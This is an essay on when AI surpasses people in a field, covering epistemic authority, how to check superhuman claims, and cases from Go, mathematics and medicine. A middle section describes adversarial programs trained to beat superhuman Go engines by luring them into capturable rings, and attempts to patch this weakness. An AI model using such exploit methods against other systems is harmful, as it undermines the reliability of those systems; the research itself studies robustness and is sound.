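# When AI Surpasses People in a Field: Epistemic Authority, Intellectual Work and Coexistence

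## What it means for AI to surpass people in one field

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as reading an X-ray or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, which began in the 1950s, people did nearly all of this work better than machines, but they no longer do. Chess and Go programs outplay every living player, and in 2026 AI models helped to settle mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Philosophers disagree about what follows. Some hold that where a machine is right more often than people are, people should defer to it, meaning they should adopt its answer because the machine gave it, not because they have checked the reasons. Others agree that the machine is right more often but deny that anyone needs to defer to it, let alone stop doing the work.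 They disagree partly about facts, but a surprising amount of the disagreement comes from vague words, especially "better" and "people".

A domain is a bounded set of tasks with its own standard of success. In Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones, the standard is winning. In reading mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to look for breast cancer, it is finding the cancers without raising false alarms about healthy women. Medicine as a whole is too broad to be a domain in this sense, because it includes both reading images and deciding when to stop treating a dying patient, and no common scale measures success at both.

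The comparison group is the people a system is measured against. It may be typical professionals, the best individual in the world, a team, or people with their own tools, and the same system can outperform one of these and lose to another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the popular phrase "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that definitions of the form "exceeds human performance" seem to succeed only because someone has chosen a favourable group without saying so.

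Whether AI surpasses people depends heavily on which people it is compared with. The philosopher Paul Thagard (2026) observes in *AI Boom or Doom?* that no one person can pass both the American medical and bar examinations, write code in dozens of programming languages and translate between English and a hundred other languages, yet current models can. This is true, and the breadth is striking, but the comparison is with a single person attempting everything. The list doesn't show whether a model would do better than a cardiologist on a question of cardiology.

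Superhuman performance means better results than a named comparison group achieves on a named task under stated conditions, including the time allowed, the tools available and the kind of case. "Superhuman at chess" is shorthand for a claim that specifies all of these, and most misunderstandings arise when people forget what the shorthand leaves out.

### Where machines have passed people

The best-known cases span seventy years.

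- 1954: The psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of some twenty studies in which simple statistical formulas nearly always predicted outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime, at least as well as clinicians did, and later reviews bore him out.
- 1997: IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match of six games.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world.
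- 2020: DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences far more accurately than any rival research group in the field's regular blind test.
- 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the others.

The comparison group differs from one entry to the next. Meehl's clinicians were working professionals, whereas Kasparov and Lee were among the best players in the world. AlphaFold's competitors were teams running their own software, because nobody works out the shape of a large protein by hand. The 2026 entry combines results that involved very different amounts of human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts how Alpöge spent months steering Claude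 through the problem, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released that October came from a single prompt each. A mathematician with a machine succeeded on the Riemann hypothesis after the whole profession had failed without one for a century and a half. That is a superhuman result by any reasonable standard, but it does not show what the machine would have done alone.

Klowden and Tao (2026) recall in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that people once considered skill at chess a good measure of intelligence, but largely stopped doing so after engines began to beat masters by searching mechanically through possible moves. A charitable reading is that the old test relied on the tendency of people who are strong at chess to have other abilities too, and that the engines showed this link to hold only for people. A less charitable reading is that people changed the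 standard because machines had met it.

### One field, general intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the range of a human mind. Definitions differ mainly in which people the machine is compared with. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, define it as a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires more skill over a narrower range, with the system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that paid work is only a subset of tasks and so hardly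 general.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but do many other things worse than a single brain. For example, he notes that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because tools make people more capable. Without a cut-off, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence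 and have it do the task, so no machine could ever count as better than people.

AlphaGo and AlphaFold meet none of these definitions, and Genewein and colleagues name both as systems that are not superintelligent, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They draw on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. Perfect play at Go improves only one term in that average. An argument that starts from superiority in one domain therefore does not support conclusions about superintelligence. Skill at finding tumours gives us no reason to consult a program about how we ought to live, though we might have one if it also surpassed us in wisdom and social skill.

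The large language models of 2026 fit neither category neatly. They work across many domains and are superhuman in several, but their ability is uneven: they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look similar or easier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Given several tries, the five best models passed every family. When they had to answer correctly every time, on repeated runs and on all four variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Questions about images produced 73% of the wrong answers across the exam. The 85.8% figure shows that easy tasks on which these models sometimes fail are not hard to find, but it does not measure their reliability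 on easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

Mollick thinks the unevenness now lies mainly in taste and judgment, and no longer in simple errors. He asked Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website with a section for each of 35 major works, which he thinks would have taken people months. Neither he nor other AI models found major errors in it, but the first version was joyless, and the model did not detect this. The miscounted mugs suggest that simple errors are still a problem, at least with pictures.

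Unevenness matters because a model's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another, whereas with people this inference works well. Someone who has proved a deep theorem surely knows that not every odd number is prime. Klowden and Tao give the claim that all odd numbers are prime as an example of a mistake that a model capable of expert mathematics might make. Models have improved since they wrote, and that particular error may well be gone, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes the broader point that models lack some of the mental processes behind human performance, so our intuitions about how their skill carries over between tasks are badly wrong. This problem hardly arose with AlphaGo, which could only play Go, but a general model will answer any question in the same fluent prose, whether or not it surpasses people in that area.

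### Epistemic authority

Being the best at a task doesn't settle whether other people should believe what you tell them. Philosophers discuss that question under the name of epistemic authority ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). Roughly, an epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than you to reach the truth in a domain and able to help you reach it. Christoph Jäger (2022) gives an exact definition in *Epistemic Authority*, a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Social Epistemology* (2025). A is an epistemic authority for a person S, in domain D, at time t and relative to a goal G such as true belief, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach that goal in D, and A has this ability because it is in a "substantially advanced" position compared with S. Benjamin Lange (2025) quotes this definition in *Epistemic Deference to AI* as his starting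 point for machines.

A patient has been coughing for weeks. Her doctor examines her, looks at a scan of her chest and tells her that she has pneumonia. He knows far more about lungs than she does, she correctly believes that he does, and he is willing to explain. He is therefore an authority for her on this subject, though this does not make him one on other subjects. If he one day told her to take 4,000 pills a day, she ought to stop treating him as her authority. Jäger borrows this example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. The words "truly believes" exclude a quack whom she trusts by mistake. The word "substantially" excludes people who are only slightly more reliable. Jäger notes that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second.

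Jäger and Lange both adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of expertise, on which an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a very substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. An expert therefore has to meet a fixed standard, whereas an authority only has to know much more than the particular person who asks. Parents who teach a small child elementary algebra are authorities for that child but not experts. Conversely, a brilliant specialist who cannot or will not make herself understood may not be an authority for her patient.

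Because authority is relative to a person, an AI system that falls well short of the best doctors may already be far enough ahead of a layperson to count as an authority for them. A system that beats the best doctors by two percentage points has technically surpassed them, but it may be too close to them to count as their authority.

Suppose a diagnostic system takes the doctor's place. It takes the scan and returns the word "pneumonia" with a probability. Its domain is images of the chest, which is narrower than the doctor's domain of lung diseases. Suppose also that the system is much more accurate within that domain than either the doctor or the patient, and that the doctor knows this. The patient may not know that the system exists, in which case she has no belief about it. Jäger points out that on definitions like his, authority does not pass along a chain, so the system can be an authority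 for the doctor, and the doctor for the patient, without the system being an authority for the patient. Whether software can be "prepared" to help anyone is disputed, though Lange thinks some systems already fill the role.

### From better scores to a changed society

Public arguments about AI often move quickly from the claim that AI scores better than people to the claim that it is an authority, then that people should hand over all or much of the work to it, and finally that society will change. Each step needs a premise that the previous one does not supply.

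Suppose that in a careful trial the diagnostic system catches more cases of pneumonia than a hospital's radiologists and raises no more false alarms. This result makes the system an authority on the next patient only if that patient resembles those in the trial. If the trial enrolled only adults and the next patient is six years old, the results give the doctor little reason to trust the system over their own reading of the scan.

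The hospital's managers now propose to do without radiologists. Even if the system is an epistemic authority on scans of adults, their proposal also assumes that a radiologist who saw both the scan and the system's answer would correct none of its mistakes, and that radiologists do nothing but read scans. The trial tested neither assumption. Moreover, a man of ninety with pneumonia may prefer not to go into hospital, and a correct diagnosis gives nobody the right to overrule him. That would require practical authority, the right to settle what people do, which is different from epistemic authority, or knowing best what is true. The two often go together. Jäger mentions the head of a fire department, who holds executive power because she understands fires. But someone still had to grant her that power, and did so because of her knowledge.

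Suppose, finally, that this hospital does hand the reading of scans to the system. Whether radiologists become rare nationwide depends on prices, the law and how many scans people want. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, so work costing a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years if the trend lasts. Cheap readings might empty radiology departments, or they might equally lead doctors to order many more scans, each with findings that a person has to explain and follow up. Genewein and colleagues expect large effects, but they say that predicting the consequences for jobs requires further assumptions, and that the tasks that still need people could become the bottleneck. This last stage does not depend on the first, since a hospital short of money may buy a system that reads scans slightly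 worse than its staff do because it costs a hundredth as much.

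## How to check a claim that AI is better than people

A headline such as "AI beats mathematicians" leaves out most of what a reader needs to check it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) illustrates what is missing with the "AI Capability Conjecture" in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. The conjecture is that at some point soon, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, with some success rate and at some level of correctness and quality. Each of the eight uses of "some" is a blank to fill in. Hardly anyone would dispute the conjecture with modest values in the blanks, but with ambitious values it implies that mathematicians cannot go on working as they do now. Two people who disagree about whether AI "can do mathematics" can both be right if they have filled in the blanks differently.

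Tao's sentence is about what AI can do, so it has no blank for the people AI is compared with. A claim that AI is better than people also needs that blank, and it should be filled in first. A good example comes from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs puzzles to test AI. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. The model clearly beat a typical volunteer, but a comparison with the median doesn't show whether it beat the best player.

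The next thing to check is exactly which problem the AI solved, because a small change in a problem can make it far easier. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the proof covered fluids driven by an outside force. The claim "AI solves Navier–Stokes" could describe either this version or the unforced one, which is the famous prize problem. Mathematicians expected the forced version to be much easier.

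The next things to check are the measure and the conditions of the test. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the second set-up is arguably the fairer comparison. Still, readers would get very different ideas of the model depending on which score they saw.

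The number of attempts matters just as much. If a system solves a problem on one try in twenty, twenty independent tries have a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of producing at least one solution. This works well if something can identify the correct attempt. In mathematics, a program called Lean can do this by checking every step of a formally written proof. Repeated attempts don't help a doctor who gets twenty conflicting diagnoses for a patient and can't tell which is correct.

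Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, applied this check to the hundreds of manuscripts on open problems that OpenAI released in October. They count 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 that the model tried. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but at the time nobody had confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that translating a problem into formal language can change its meaning, and the checker will then approve a correct proof of something else. Even so, solving 6% of a list of open problems at that price is astonishing.

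Tao complains that most public evidence lacks such figures, since companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test in *FrontierMath Erdős* to address this complaint. They chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, gave five AI models $300 for each problem and no human help, and accepted only proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none. The 3% is a better result than it sounds, because human mathematicians had solved none of the 68.

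Adamczewski and Bloom concede that their test cannot determine whether the answers were already published. A model may reproduce a proof from its training data or combine known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians do all the time, and it can be hard to tell where a given proof falls between the two.

The last check is how the system behaves outside the test, and the best evidence on this comes from Go.

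### Go: superhuman programs that lose to bad play

AlphaGo's four-to-one win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 passes most of these checks. The opponent was a top player, the task was a full game under standard rules, and winning is an unambiguous measure. AlphaGo lost only the fourth game, where it made a string of mistakes after Lee's move 78, which it had rated as very unlikely. That loss looked like a minor exception to a decisive result, and later programs were far stronger than any professional.

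In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for more such blemishes in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which many professionals use to analyse their games. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it learned to beat that one opponent. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo explored 4,096 continuations before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it explored ten million continuations, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

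The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. The same player also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

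KataGo's team began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the repaired program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then examined three repairs: more training on ring positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender improved in turn, and a program built on a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all three. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker still won 81% of games against the defender at a superhuman setting, with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. *Adversarial policies in Go* names five other superhuman programs that lose to the same kind of attack.

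The repairs did make the attack harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that KataGo's December 2023 network lost 65% of games when it examined 4,096 continuations per move, but only 27% when it examined 65,536. An attack using a larger ring then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 continuations. KataGo has kept training since then, so today's rate may well be different.

KataGo is certainly superhuman against people who try to win by playing good Go, but it was not superhuman against people who had studied this weakness when Wang and colleagues tested it. The program can still be called superhuman if the comparison group is stated in full, but the word then no longer means that no person can win. A defender of the program could fairly reply that people have weaknesses too, and that nobody has ever trained an adversary against a frozen copy of Lee Sedol. However, a person who lost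 one ring of stones would look out for the next, and Tseng and colleagues note that novices easily learn a defence that KataGo failed to learn from a great many examples.

How much this matters in other domains depends on who chooses the cases. Tumours do not adapt to the program that reads the scan, so good average accuracy on similar patients is a reasonable guide to how it will do on the next one. But a bank's fraud detector faces people who search for its weak spots, so its record may look excellent until one of them succeeds.

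### First Proof: ten unpublished problems

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on research problems they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the round that ended in June 2026. Contributors supplied ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, software that calls a model many times and checks and combines its answers. Thirty specialists refereed the anonymous solutions, with two or three for each. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

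Together, the four systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed seven. The harness ProofCouncil passed six and produced nothing on another because of a technical fault. Tao cites the round as independent evidence, and it largely is, though he was a principal investigator of one of the harnesses.

Nature reported that the models had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, but nobody measured how a top mathematician would do on all ten problems in 24 hours. The contributors scored ten out of ten only because the organisers had asked for problems that the contributors had already solved. Each had solved one, in their own specialty, over days or months. The organisers had also tried out the problems on weaker models in April, and those models had solved none of the final ten. Both choices made AI look worse. The eight-page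 limit made AI look better, because it kept out the long projects that take up much of a mathematician's career.

A problem's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for the AI systems. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the work behind Problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless solution for $11. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on Problem 4, and all four systems failed to solve it. ChatGPT quoted a theorem nearly the same as the problem and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such theorem.

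Problem 2 shows why it matters whether a usable proof has already been published. Richard Schwartz adapted the problem from his own proof of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof, and two of them did not cite his paper. All three solutions are correct, but they match what Schwartz expected of a good graduate student who knew his proof, rather than his own achievement in finding it. On Problem 5, by contrast, ProofCouncil found a proof that differed from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result.

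Even expert marking leaves some doubt. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for programs that check proofs. It dropped the weakest system and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 out of roughly 30. The referees often differed only over whether a proof needed small repairs, so their disagreement does not make the seven passes unreliable, but it does make a one-problem difference between two systems hard to interpret.

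New results surpassed the June scores within four months. On 14 October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round, which used ten new problems with proofs of up to twelve pages. Each problem was solved by at least one system, not counting faults in citation and writing.

| System | Round | Problems solved, of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | June | 6 | $3,186 |
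| UCLA Moonshot Harness | June | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | June | 1 | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil | October | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 | $36 |
| Humanize | October | 0 | about $2,000 |

Humanize, which scored zero, runs on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, so "AI" in these claims means some AI tools and not others. Cost also matters. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the harness cost about $350 a problem in June, compared with $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Of the nine problems that both systems completed, ProofCouncil solved six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four.

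GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten in October is compatible with its 3% on the Erdős problems because the tasks were different. Specialists had solved the October problems in days or months, while everyone who had tried the Erdős problems had failed. By November, mathematicians working with AI had proved conjectures far harder than anything in either First Proof round. The pooled seven out of ten from the June round is out of date as a measure of AI mathematics, since it describes the models of May 2026.

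The June problems cannot be used for this kind of test again, because their solutions are now online. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later system, Ansatz, whose developers ran it on the same ten problems with web search switched off. AI models graded its solutions, so its results cannot be compared directly with those of systems graded by human referees.

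### Medicine and the answer-key problem

Mathematicians can check a proof that they could not have found themselves, so they can recognise a machine that outdoes them. But before anyone can test a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, someone has to decide which patients really had it. Often a panel of radiologists decides by majority vote, and their verdict becomes the answer key. A program that disagrees with the panel is then marked wrong, even when the panel is mistaken.

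Suppose three radiologists are each right about 90% of patients and make their mistakes independently. Their majority verdict, used as the answer key, is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). A program that was always right would score 97.2% against this key, while a program that copied the panel's verdicts, mistakes included, would score 100%. A fourth radiologist, as good as the other three, would score about 88%. The test can show that a program is better than a single radiologist, but not that it is better than the panel. If the program was also trained on the same radiologists' labels, it may have learned to repeat their mistakes, which would raise its score.

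Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had high accuracy scores, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them out. The managers came to suspect the labels, which record experts' verdicts but not how experts deal with doubt in practice. An unsure radiologist can look up the patient's earlier scans or phone the doctor who ordered the new one, but a label made from a single image includes none of this. Drogt and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Guidance for Reporting and Evaluating Claims of AI Outperforming Human Doctors*, object that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often too vague about what the AI did better and in what setting, and that the evidence for many of them is weak.

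Researchers can show that a program is better than every expert involved if something other than expert opinion eventually reveals the truth. With breast cancer, a laboratory can examine a tissue sample, and a tumour that every radiologist missed usually becomes apparent within a few years. But doctors take samples only from women whose scans looked suspicious to someone, so a trial has to follow the others for long enough to find the missed cancers. Claims about pneumonia are harder to check because doctors often rely partly on the X-ray to make the diagnosis. Researchers can still take the scans on which the program and a panel of radiologists disagreed and show them to new experts, without revealing which verdict came from the program. If the new experts side with the program most of the time, that is real evidence that it outdid the panel, though they are also radiologists and may share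 the panel's blind spots.

### Law, policy and philosophy

In law, it is easy to confuse predicting a decision with making a good one. A program could forecast rulings better than any lawyer, and we could check this against the actual rulings, but that wouldn't tell us whether the court ruled correctly. One could instead test whether a program predicts the outcomes of appeals better than trial judges do, but this would make the highest court's decisions the answer key, as the radiologists' panel's were. No program could then count as better than that court, however badly the court reasoned.

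More can be checked in policy, because a forecast that a higher minimum wage will eliminate 50,000 jobs is either roughly right or wrong. But nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without the increase, so economists have to estimate it, and they disagree about how. Even if a program forecast the effects better than any economist, that would not show whether higher pay for many workers is worth the loss of work for some, which is a large part of what people mean by a good policy.

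Philosophy has the fewest agreed answers to check a program against. Philosophers can check whether an argument is valid and whether an essay reports Kant accurately, and a program might surpass them at both. But they disagree on the main questions, so a panel of utilitarians will not give the same marks as a panel of Kantians. If philosophers preferred a program's essays to their colleagues' without knowing who wrote them, this would show that the program writes what philosophers admire. They may well admire clarity and attention to likely objections, but they could just as easily prefer a brilliant defence of a false view.

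It would be more telling if a program raised an objection that led philosophers to give up a view they had defended. They would have been inclined to resist the objection, and other philosophers could check it themselves. A few such cases would be good evidence that the program had found something the experts had missed, but they would not justify trusting its next conclusion when nobody could follow its argument.

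## How to judge whether AI can be an epistemic authority

Suppose a fair trial has shown that a diagnostic system finds pneumonia on chest scans much more accurately than a hospital's doctors. Philosophers still disagree about whether this makes it an epistemic authority for those doctors, mostly because they disagree about what an authority must be. Those who think accuracy is enough tend to conclude that a doctor ought to believe the system when it contradicts her, while those who also require an authority to have beliefs, understanding or accountability tend to deny this.

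### Beliefs or results

Alvin Goldman's account judges expertise by a person's true and false beliefs, so something without beliefs cannot be an expert. As Lange presents Goldman's view, an authority must also be able to communicate the reasons for its judgments. A program that returns only "pneumonia, 94%" gives no reasons, and few people would say it believes anything about the patient.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out an argument that large language models (LLMs) cannot be epistemic authorities. According to this argument, being an authority in a domain means knowing or understanding much more about it than novices do. Knowing and understanding require beliefs or similar states of mind, which LLMs lack.

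The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), considers crediting the models with beliefs but prefers to change the definition of authority, because people deal with chatbots in many of the ways novices deal with experts. On his account, users defer to a model when they treat its outputs as signs of what is true, strong enough for them to believe what the outputs suggest. The outputs must be reliably connected to the truth, but they don't have to come from a mind. Lange reaches a similar view by starting from the claim that some AI systems already serve as authorities. He finds this so plausible that he counts it as a reason to reject the belief requirement, but this will persuade only readers who share his intuition.

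A better way to decide is to ask what the patient loses if her source has no beliefs. She wants to know what is wrong with her. If two sources are equally accurate and she can only read their answers, she learns no more from the one that has beliefs. Reasons do add something, because other people can check them. A doctor who points to a shadow in the lower left lung, for example, gives a colleague something to examine. Goldman's two requirements should therefore be considered separately. A language model can at least appear to meet the second, since it will produce reasons on request, though they may not be the reasons that led to its answer.

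The requirement that an epistemic authority have beliefs has some merit. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi et al., 2025) coins the word "Epistemia" for a situation in which systems give fluent, convincing answers without the processes by which people form, test and revise beliefs. A doctor who believes her patient has pneumonia will be surprised and think again when the antibiotics fail, while a program that looks at one scan and stops will not. But researchers can test whether a system corrects itself when given new evidence without first settling whether it has beliefs.

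Hauswald's definition, by contrast, lets in too much. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, points out that tree rings would count as an epistemic authority on this definition because they reliably show a tree's age. Jäger's definition excludes them because a tree is not prepared to help anybody, but the word "prepared" also caused trouble for software. One could instead require that a source respond to a person's own questions across a whole domain. This excludes the tree, but it also puts the pneumonia program, which answers one question about one kind of picture, closer to the tree than to the doctor. A general language model would be closer to the doctor, even if it read scans less well than the pneumonia program.

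Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue against using accuracy to judge whether AI is an expert or an authority. They draw on virtue epistemology, which judges knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the knower, and argue that expertise requires understanding and abilities that AI systems lack, however good their predictions. A person who has successfully made a system her own forms a "hybrid" agent with it. This hybrid can be both an expert and an authority, and they think the question of whom to trust should be about the hybrid. AI by itself can have only a weak authority in certain contexts, according to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice.

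This describes some cases well. A radiologist who knows that the program was trained only on scans of adults will disregard its answer for a child, so the two together do better than the program alone. But suppose a hospital assistant loads the scans, reads out the answers and cannot tell a good one from a bad one. The pair is then only as accurate as the program. If the pair is an authority, everything that makes it one comes from the program. If it is not, because the assistant hasn't mastered the program, then the patient's most accurate source has at most weak authority, yet she would be foolish to ignore it. The same difficulty arises in mathematics. In the June round of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved problems from a single prompt, and whoever pasted in the prompt contributed nothing to the proofs.

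Ferrario and colleagues would presumably say that the assistant has not made the program her own, and they could add that nobody should trust a system unless someone can notice when it goes wrong. That seems right, but the person who notices need not be the one who delivers the answer. A team could check for errors by comparing the program's past answers with patients' later diagnoses every month, without contributing anything to the answer about today's patient.

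### Indifference to truth and accountability

Mizrahi gives two arguments of his own, neither of which depends on whether models have beliefs. The first uses "bullshit" as a technical term, which most writers in this debate take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth, a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. Mizrahi argues that if language models are bullshit machines in this sense, they do not deserve the respect due to an epistemic authority. His second argument is that they do not deserve it if they cannot take responsibility for their outputs and nobody can hold them accountable.

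Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, which had published Mizrahi's paper, and used the title to ask why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". Mizrahi (2026) answered in *No Such Thing as Reliable Bullshit Machines* that such machines could not exist if bullshitting is not a reliable way of arriving at truths.

This answer is correct if "bullshitting" means an unreliable process, but Frankfurt used the word for an attitude, indifference to the truth. In people the two usually go together. A salesman who doesn't care whether his claims are true will be right mainly by luck, because nothing else ties what he says to the facts. A mercury thermometer doesn't care about the temperature either, but it is accurate because mercury expands as it warms. Training that rewards correct answers may similarly make a language model reliable, even if the model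 is indifferent to the truth. We have to test the model in a given domain to find out whether it is reliable there, because calling it a "bullshit machine" doesn't tell us how often it is right.

The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt's *Output first* proposes judging bullshit by the quality of what a model produces instead of by any attitude behind it. By this standard, a model can produce bullshit on one occasion and not on another, which fits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's mixed results in First Proof much better than a standard based on attitude does. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes 2025) argues that people can learn even from a source that is indifferent to truth when they can check what it tells them. Larry Guth, for example, could look in his own paper for the theorem that ChatGPT had wrongly credited to him. A patient asking about a cough can't check the answer this way, so it matters a great deal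 to her how often that particular model is right about lung conditions.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) makes a more general version of the argument from accountability, holding that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Responsibility may bear on whether an answer is true because people who will suffer for their mistakes have a motive to avoid them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) observes that current AI systems stake no reputation on what they claim, and that the scientific community cannot sanction them as it sanctions its members, though it can hold their developers to account. Where nobody has measured how accurate a source is, a reputation to lose is useful evidence of its accuracy.

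Knowing who answers for a claim is much less useful once someone has measured the source's accuracy. Suppose a town receives a hundred anonymous letters over the years, each predicting whether the river will flood that month, and 99 turn out to be right. The town would be unwise to ignore the next letter because it was unsigned. Sparrow and his co-authors could reply that someone in the town kept count and now vouches for the count. In most real cases someone does, because the researchers who ran a trial answer for its results. But they answer for the system's overall record, which is much less than answering for each thing it tells a patient.

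Responsibility also matters after a mistake, when a patient who received the wrong treatment wants somebody to explain it and put it right. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) considers researchers who hand part of their intellectual work to AI built into or connected to their minds. It argues that they remain just as responsible for errors in what they publish, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the AI's designers. If something similar is true of a doctor who uses a diagnostic program, she has to answer for a diagnosis even when the program was better able to make it, which is uncomfortable for her but not contradictory.

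### Instrument, expert or testifier

Patients reasonably trust doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, because of the doctors' training and results and because other doctors can follow the reasoning and object to it. With many AI systems, nobody is in a position to check the reasoning in this way. Defenders of AI authority often argue that patients may trust an AI system as they trust a doctor, since they cannot follow its workings either. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denies that this shared opacity makes doctors and machines two "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. She is right that opacity alone doesn't justify trust, since a patient can't follow a quack's reasoning either.

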